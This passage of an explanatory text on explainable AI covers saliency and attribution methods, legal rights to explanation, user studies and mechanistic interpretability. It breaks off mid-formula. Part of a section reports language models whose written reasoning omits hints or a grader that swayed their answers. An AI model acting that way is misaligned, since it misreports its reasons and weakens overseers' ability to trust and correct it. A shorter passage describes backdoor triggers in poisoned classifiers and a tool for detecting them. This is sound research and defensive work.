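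Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to look for faults in the first two layers of the Toronto team's network. Most first-layer filters responded either to very fine detail or to very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, which happens when a system samples a fine pattern too rarely and records a coarser one that isn't there. The Toronto network moved its first filters 4 pixels at a time. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels, filters at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 land on points 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the stripe pattern, so the stripes seem to repeat every 20 pixels. Moving the filters 2 pixels at a time records these stripes correctly.

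They made that change and also reduced the first filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. These are their results on the validation photographs:

| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of the Toronto network | 18.1% |
| Revised network | 16.5% |
| Revised network with larger middle layers | 16.0% |
| Five revised networks, averaged | 15.3% |
| Those five and the larger one, averaged | 14.7% |

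On the test set, the last combination had an error of 14.8%, lower than the Toronto team's 15.3%, although that team had used extra photographs. The pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because Zeiler and Fergus also restored connections in the third, fourth and fifth layers that the Toronto team had left out when it split its network between two processors. They did not measure the effect of each change separately. Finding two faults also did not explain why the network had done so well despite them.

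### Engineers and scientists

Researchers' interest in explanations grew quickly after 2015, partly because people with very different purposes wanted them. Engineers mainly want to find and fix faults. For example, an attacker can "poison" a classifier by adding training pictures that contain a trigger, such as a small patch of colour, so that the finished classifier gives a wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by Matt Turek, who managed a large American research programme on the subject, describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that generates altered pictures hinting at what the trigger looks like. The hints can be rough because the user then tests them, pasting a likely trigger into other pictures to see whether the answers change. In September 2020, a person with this tool could detect poisoned classifiers better than the automatic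 systems of the time.

Scientists want knowledge that applies beyond one network. Zeiler and Fergus called the lack of insight into how networks work "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, apart from any fault it might hide. Scientists may also hope to learn about the world from a network. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a network could tell with high accuracy whether a photograph of a retina came from a man or a woman, which eye doctors could not do. This showed that the photographs contained a difference, but doctors needed an explanation to find out what it was.

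### Advice that soldiers could use

In May 2017, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched the programme that Turek later managed. The programme helped make "XAI" a common name for the field. Gunning and Aha describe its intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's advice but did not build the system. For example, an intelligence analyst might have to decide which suspicious activities to investigate from a list produced by a program that often raises false alarms. DARPA wanted explanations that would help such users judge when a system was likely to succeed or fail.

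Eleven teams developed the technology, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. DARPA funded three approaches: changing deep networks so that they learned features people could understand more easily, building other kinds of models that were readable from the start, and experimenting on a finished black box to produce a simpler approximation of it. TREPAN had taken the third approach, and LIME, a method from 2016, does the same for single predictions.

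The programme treated explanations as something to test on people. In the planned experiments, users would do a task with one of four systems:

- the new system with full explanations
- the new system with partial explanations
- the new system without explanations
- a standard system that could not give any

Researchers would compare the versions of the new system to see whether the explanations help, and compare it with the standard system to see whether people would be better off using that instead. They would measure whether users liked the explanations, but also how well users understood the system and did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

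About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, most of them online and unsupervised. Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging for an analyst who has to catch false alarms. The preference alone is weak evidence that explanations help, because people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

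In one study, researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used a program that looked for collapsed lungs in X-rays and explained each answer by showing similar examples. Radiologists could predict the program's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Being able to predict the answer helps a doctor work with the program, but protects patients only if the doctor can also tell when the answer is wrong. In another project, people gave a self-driving system written advice, which made the system safer and increased their trust in it far more than explanations alone did. The extra trust could have been dangerous if the system had not also become safer.

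Some of the original plans proved too ambitious. DARPA had asked the psychology team for a computational model of how people explain things, but the team produced only descriptive ones. DARPA had also planned to test all the teams on common problems, but instead let them choose a wide range of their own. The variety makes it hard to say which team's explanations worked best.

### Credit and sentencing scores

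People who are refused a loan by an AI system may want an explanation so that they can dispute the result. Unlike the people who use the system, they did not choose it. American lenders have had to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, long before deep learning.

Criminal courts faced the issue in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison. The judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Loomis objected that he couldn't check how the program had calculated his score, because the company treated the method as a trade secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consider such scores but not let them determine a sentence, and that the scores must come with a written warning about their limits, including the secrecy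 of the method.

Public demands for explanation grew at the same time as deep learning, but the best-known disputes were often about secrecy. The company behind COMPAS could have told Loomis how its formula worked without anyone understanding deep networks, but it did not want to publish the formula.

### Does European law give a right to an explanation?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts important decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Lawyers disagreed about whether it also entitles people to an explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. Article 22, which is binding, gives people the right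 to have a human step in, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and her co-authors took this to mean a general description of the system, not the reasons for one person's result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

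The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, sent her a score that showed very good credit, despite the refusal. Its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was wrong.

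The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because they can't contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. This is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. Even if its system is complicated, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step isn't enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

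The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with 60 points, and an applicant has 52. If living at the same address for three years instead of one would add 10 points, the lender can tell her that she would have been accepted if she had lived there two years longer. She can understand this without seeing the formula, and if she has already lived there for three years, she knows what to contest. But the lender could mention this factor and leave out a more awkward one, such as her postcode. The lender's duty to make clear which data it used gives some protection against this.

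A lender can find such changes by rerunning its model with different data, even if the model is a deep network that nobody understands. The ruling therefore doesn't require companies to work out how their models operate internally. Explaining a decision through such changes works best when the applicant understands what each input means. With an image classifier, the change might be an adversarial one that nobody can see, and telling a person about it would be accurate but almost useless.

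Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must show the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore did not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The European ruling protects people better than the American ruling protected Loomis, because someone outside the company can check its account even if the person affected never sees the formula.

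The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the agency's customer "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq explains. That ruling makes it harder for a credit agency to argue that it only supplies a score and that its customer makes the decision.

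Article 86 of the European Union's *AI Act* goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that a company or public authority bases on an AI system's output even if a person approves the result. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to certain high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

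The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act, including Article 86, became generally applicable. But the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Article 86 is therefore formally in force but will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

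### Could one explanation serve everyone?

The people asking for explanations want answers to different questions:

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What is wrong with the network? | A suspected fault that can be tested, such as aliasing |
| Scientist | What has it learned, and why does it work? | An account that also holds for other networks |
| Analyst or soldier | Should I act on this answer? | Signs of when the system tends to be wrong |
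| Refused applicant | Why was I refused, and can I contest it? | The data used and the changes that would have altered the result |
| Judge | Is the company's account true? | Access to the system and its records |

No single explanation could do all of this well. One detailed enough for an engineer to repair a credit model would probably fail the European requirement to be concise and intelligible. An applicant may be satisfied to learn that two more years at the same address would have led to approval, but that would hardly help an engineer find out why the model does badly in a whole region. An analyst with only a minute to decide can't use either kind of explanation.

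All these explanations might still come from the same knowledge. If people understood a network as well as the Stanford team understood MYCIN, they could write one account for the engineer and another for the applicant. Researchers who try to work out the circuits inside networks hope for something like this. But Clancey's students needed a medical fact about children's teeth that was not in the program. An applicant may similarly want to know why a lender considers it fair to use her address, which no analysis of the model's weights can explain.

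Most methods in use now, such as saliency maps and SHAP, do not require that level of understanding. Each produces one kind of explanation for a finished model, so users have to choose a method that suits their question. The explanation also has to be true of the system. CK could easily read that she had very good credit and that her data had equal weight, but she could not tell whether these statements described the assessment that had lost her the contract.

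## How do explanation methods work, and can they be trusted?

Most methods for explaining a single answer are attribution methods, which score each part of the input by its importance to that answer. In a photograph, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

An input's importance can mean two things, even in a linear model. Suppose a score is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, so the score is 9. Raising *a* by one would change the score three times as much as raising *b* by one, but *b* supplied 6 of the 9 points. The sensitivities, 3 and 1, show how to change the score, and the shares, 3 and 6, show where it came from. Some explanation methods estimate sensitivities and others estimate shares, and people often mistake one for the other.

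### Sensitivity: gradients and Grad-CAM

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, estimated sensitivities for every pixel. A network's score *S* for a class is not a linear function of the photograph *I*, but close to one particular photograph *I*₀ it is nearly linear:

*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

Backpropagation finds these derivatives for all the pixels in one pass, with the weights held fixed. For each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest derivative across the three colour channels, ignoring sign.

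Such maps contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and his co-authors used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest and got a top-5 localisation error of 46.4%, although the network had learned only from labels. Their 2012 entry, which used Fisher vectors and learned from hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 50.0%. The 2013 winner, which also learned from boxes, had an error of 29.9%.

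Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to things like parts of objects but still record where they are. For each feature map *A*ᵏ, the method averages the derivative of the class score over all *Z* positions, and then uses these averages to combine the maps:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ

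heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ)

Suppose one map responds to snouts and has an average derivative of 0.5 for "dog", while another responds to whiskers and has −0.3. Where the snout map is 4 and the whisker map is 0, the heatmap shows 2. Where they are 1 and 4, the sum is −0.7, and the ReLU turns it into 0. This keeps a cat in the same photograph out of the heatmap for "dog". The heatmap is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in a typical network of the time, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied it by a sharper map from Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the pixels but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

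Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM map for the dog still highlighted the dog. They counted this as robustness, but it also means that a heatmap can look sensible even when the network's answer is badly wrong.

### Shares: relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method that later exposed the copyright tags on horse photographs. It starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. Nothing is lost on the way, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit. *Layer-Wise Relevance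 Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) gives the basic rule as

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* in the layer below contributed to it.

A small network could compute the score 3*a* + *b* with two units. The first adds *a* and *b*, which gives 7, and the second doubles *a*, which gives 2. Relevance propagation works backwards from the score of 9, assigning 7 to the first unit and 2 to the second. The first unit's 7 splits into 1 for *a* and 6 for *b*, and the second unit's 2 all goes to *a*. In total, *a* gets 3 and *b* gets 6, the same shares as before. Each share equals the input multiplied by its gradient, and the basic version of relevance propagation always gives this product in ReLU networks without biases. Practitioners often use other rules, such as dividing relevance only among positive contributions,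 and these can produce a different heatmap for the same answer.

A gradient can be zero even when the score depends on the feature, a weakness that methods based on shares try to avoid. Suppose a score equals the visible area *x* of a horse until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would leave the horse blank. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the input, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input. Here the path runs from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the result is ½ × 2 = 1, the whole score.

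### LIME: fitting a simple model around one photograph

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which needs only a model's answers and therefore works with any model. To explain a photograph, it does the following:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and get the model's probability for each copy.
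3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which patches are present, using only a few patches.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where *f*(*z*) is the original model's answer for copy *z*. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), so it shrinks as the distance *D* from the original grows. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made this penalty infinite for any *g* that used more than a set number of patches.

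Take a horse photograph with two cues, a copyright tag and the outline of the horse:

| Cues present | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Tag only | 0.90 |
| Outline only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.95 |

If the weight is 1 for the full photograph and halves for each missing cue, the best linear fit is

*g* = 0.567 + 0.3 × tag + 0.1 × outline

So in LIME's explanation, the tag is three times as important as the outline. The linear model predicts 0.967 for the full photograph instead of 0.95 because it can't represent the overlap between the two cues. The importance scores also depend on how fast the weights shrink. With equal weights for all four versions, the tag would get 0.325 and the outline 0.125.

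Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words for each document, so the right explanation was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The researchers acknowledged that greying out patches can't explain every model. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no patch is responsible. A linear fit can also be poor if the model behaves irregularly even close to the original photograph.

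### SHAP: a fair division of credit

SHAP borrows a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. It adds the cues one at a time, records how much each raises the probability, and averages over all possible orders:

| Order | Tag adds | Outline adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, then outline | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Outline, then tag | 0.25 | 0.20 |
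| Average | 0.325 | 0.125 |

The two averages add up to 0.45, exactly the rise from 0.5 to 0.95. The general formula for cue *i* among *M* cues is

φᵢ = Σ (|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!) × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

The sum covers every set *S* of the other cues, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the cues in *S* are present.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME, relevance propagation and several other methods all explain an answer as a sum of one number per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

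- The numbers add up to the model's output, starting from a base value.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

They also found weights that make LIME's linear fit produce Shapley values. When *s* of the *M* cues are present, the weight is (*M* − 1) / (*C* × *s* × (*M* − *s*)), where *C* is the number of ways to choose *s* cues out of *M*. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, which forces the fit to match those two outputs exactly. An exact calculation requires the output for every combination of cues. Because 20 patches have over a million combinations, SHAP usually relies on sampling or approximations.

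The proof is sound, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it applies only after someone has chosen *v*, and that this choice matters. Most models can't run with an input missing, so something has to take its place. Consider a lender's model that outputs 1 for high income and 0 for low income. It ignores spending, but in the data, high spenders always have high incomes and low spenders always have low ones. Half of the applicants are in each group, so the average output is 0.5. For an applicant with high income and high spending, there are two common ways to proceed:

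| How to fill in a missing input | Income gets | Spending gets |
|---|---|---|
| Use only applicants who match the known input | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Draw it from all applicants, ignoring the known input | 0.50 | 0 |

Both versions satisfy the three conditions. The first gives spending half the credit, even though the model never uses it, because income can be inferred from spending. The second correctly gives spending no credit, but it has to run the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as high income with low spending.

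Retraining the lender's model might produce one that is just as accurate but uses spending instead of income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This may not bother an auditor studying one finished model, but it should concern a scientist trying to learn which feature matters in the world, because another training run could reverse the ranking.

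### Faults that explanations helped to find

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

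| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow simply by looking again. The fault was also easy to show, since snow fills whole patches and anyone can see that it isn't part of the animal.

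LIME also exposed an unintended fault in a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier labeled 94% of the posts in its test set correctly, but LIME's explanation of one answer highlighted words from the post's headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored 88.6% on the original test set but 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who relied on the test score would have picked the worse classifier. People with no training in machine learning improved the original classifier considerably by reading LIME's explanations and removing irrelevant words.

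Selvaraju and colleagues found a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. They had collected 250 training pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same source but scored only 82% on its final test. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number of pictures the same, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

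In all three cases, people could immediately recognise the wrong reason. Recognising one is harder when the cue is a legitimate part of the data. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The cue was accurate, but it would mislead doctors if the hospital's visiting habits changed.

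### Does the heatmap depend on what the network learned?

A heatmap can highlight the bird in a photograph without reflecting how the network recognised it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the first layer. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

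Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when no trained weights were left. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the signs of the values quickly became unrelated to the original signs, but a person could still make out the bird after several stages of randomization.

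Adebayo and colleagues worked out where these misleading pictures come from. Integrated Gradients multiplies something like a gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is. Even random gradients therefore produce a picture that looks like a digit. Convolution has a similar effect. Neighbouring positions in a uniform area activate the same ReLUs, but the pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filters are random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

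This makes some earlier evidence for Guided Grad-CAM look weaker. In a test by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 people compared its heatmaps from two networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16, that had given the same correct answer. They tended to judge VGG-16, the more accurate network, more reliable. But the networks had different architectures, and heatmaps can depend on architecture even without training. People may have been reacting to that difference rather than to what the networks had learned.

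Later researchers disputed how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Its pictures contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. On these, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a photograph with a single object, a good explanation may look much like a picture of the edges, so the original test can't easily distinguish the two.

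If a method fails the test, that is still a good reason not to use it to find faults in a network trained on ordinary photographs. But passing is only weak evidence that a method works. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would also pass, because it would produce a different picture every time.

### What attributions cannot tell a user

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are "complete", meaning that their numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. This sounds like an advantage, but it can mislead people who want to know what would happen if an input changed. Suppose two lenders give the following credit scores, and everything else about the applicant stays the same:

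| Savings | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| €10,000 | 70 | 50 |
| €20,000 | 60 | 60 |
| €30,000 | 50 | 70 |

An applicant with €20,000 gets an attribution of +20 for savings from both lenders. More savings would raise her score at lender B but lower it at lender A, and she cannot tell from the attribution which lender she is dealing with. If a score returned to 40 at €20,000, the attribution would be zero, even though savings strongly affected the score.

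Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs of models exist for any input, any attribution and any pair of local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. The model only has to be flexible enough, as ReLU networks normally are, and the method has to be complete and satisfy a condition about models that simply add up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify. If a user applies any rule at all to the attribution, then in the worst case

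chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there + chance of ruling it out when it is not ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. Plain gradients escape the theorem for very small changes, because they measure exactly that.

To test whether the worst case occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method's explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended noticeably on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh, however, because it concerned the effects of single pixels, which few people want to know.

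*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, and also covers gradients and counterfactual explanations, which Europe's Court of Justice suggested for credit decisions. It shows in theory that, for tabular data, these methods are informative only if the model's complexity is limited and the person receiving the explanation knows the limit. For instance, if the applicant knew that her score rose or fell in a straight line with her savings, she could work out from the +20 that each extra €1,000 would add one point.

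A simpler remedy is to change an input and run the model again. Either lender could recalculate the score with €30,000. This takes many more runs when many inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark would take roughly 20,000 runs to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1%. Their calculation assumes that the output can't change faster than the pixels do.

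### Do people decide better with explanations?

An imperfect explanation might still help a doctor notice that a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of realistic cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half also saw heatmap-style explanations.

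| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

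The explanations did contain the necessary clue. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The students who saw the husky had an easier task, because the background was obviously irrelevant and they were asked directly whether they trusted the classifier. A clinician who sees a highlighted area of an X-ray has to work out what the model found there while also diagnosing the patient.

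To test whether explanations help people, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the AI's predictions without explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a controlled study, using two real datasets, in which predictions alone generally made people more accurate and explanations added no clear benefit. The researchers noted that without the predictions-only group, they would have wrongly concluded that explanations had helped. A study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans found the same pattern. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, they were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight studies, about 16% of those it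 assessed, to have a low risk of bias.

Other experiments have found large benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared experts who saw an AI's predictions with experts who also saw heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the heatmaps cut the median error rate by a factor of five. A plausible reason is that heatmaps help most when they point to something a person can check by eye. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, found that some reported better decisions or less over-reliance on AI, while others reported no effect. Developers therefore have to test an explanation on the people and the task it is meant for, and can't assume that a heatmap will protect users from a faulty model.

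### Explanations in words

Language models can write out reasons that anyone can read, and experiments have begun to give doctors these explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which 101 radiologists got GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Such a trial can show which format helps doctors most, but not whether the written reasoning led the model to its diagnosis.

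Researchers test a model's explanation of its own answer by changing something in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions with a nudge toward a particular answer. In some, the right answer to every worked example was "A". In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. The nudges changed many answers, and the models wrote plausible arguments for their new choices. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a nudged answer mentioned the nudge.

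Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models hints, for example that a professor believed the answer was "C". In the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These percentages are for older models and for hints that researchers chose, so they may not apply to current systems in ordinary use. But there are signs that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes took a grader into account without saying so in its reasoning, which suggests that newer models still leave out some of their reasons.

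One advantage of written reasons over heatmaps is that they are specific enough to test. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is her income, a researcher can raise the income and run the model again. If the model still rejects her, either income was not the reason or the explanation left out another reason that was enough by itself.

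## How much of a network's inner working can now be read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculation that produces a network's answer. A person can look at a heatmap or read a model's written reasons and still know nothing about that calculation. Much of the early work was on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the convolutional network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest.

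### Neurons first, then weights

Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* compares a network to code in which question marks replace every definition, as in "is_car = ???". To fill in the definitions, researchers have to work out what each neuron detects before they can work out what the weights between neurons do, because a weight of, say, 0.8 between neurons 12 and 40 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what those neurons detect.

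In this work, a whole feature map counts as one neuron, because the same filter produces its value at every position. Counted this way, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a small team to go through, which Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) set out to do in *Thread*. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most and used feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the neuron's output.

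In *Zoom in*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that most of what they found could be explained as neurons that detect meaningful features, connected by weights into circuits that people can also understand. For example, a circle detector takes its input from curve detectors, and a dog-head detector takes its input from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

The car detector is the easiest circuit to follow. It takes input from neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies, and its filter has different weights for the top and bottom of the area it covers. With invented numbers, and leaving out the car bodies, the filter looks like this:

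| | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the window neuron outputs 3 at the top of a photograph of a car and the wheel neuron outputs 3 at the bottom. The sum is 3 + 3 = 6. An office building has windows at the top and the bottom, so its sum is 3 − 3 = 0. An upside-down car gives −6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Someone who can read these weights can predict that the neuron won't respond to an upside-down car without testing it on one.

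In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used InceptionV1's weights to determine how its curve detectors work, then rebuilt the method as an artificial network they could interpret. Their description was complete enough to write a network from, as Lillicrap and Kording had asked, but it covered only a small early part of InceptionV1.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Assigning each neuron a single function seemed to stop working in the later layers of InceptionV1. The best-known exception was neuron 4e:55, which responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated functions. In the last layer, hardly any neurons seemed to have a single clear function.

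The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do this if each concept activates a combination of neurons instead of one. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts, because there are six ways to choose a pair. Let cats activate neurons 1 and 2, cars 1 and 3, and trees 2 and 4. A neuron in the next layer can then detect cats by computing

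ReLU(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1)

A cat gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a car gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. But a car parked beside a tree activates all four neurons, so the cat detector gives 1 even though there is no cat. The method works only if the concepts rarely appear together. In that case, a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 1,000 neurons have 499,500 pairs.

If networks do this, studying one neuron at a time is nearly hopeless. Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars only because those pairs happened to be available, and many other assignments would have worked. *Zoom in* included a circuit that seemed to show a network doing this, in which a car feature spread into a group of neurons for dogs.

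### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

Researchers responded by training a second model to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder takes the outputs *x* of a layer, turns them into a much longer list *f*, and then tries to recover *x* from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

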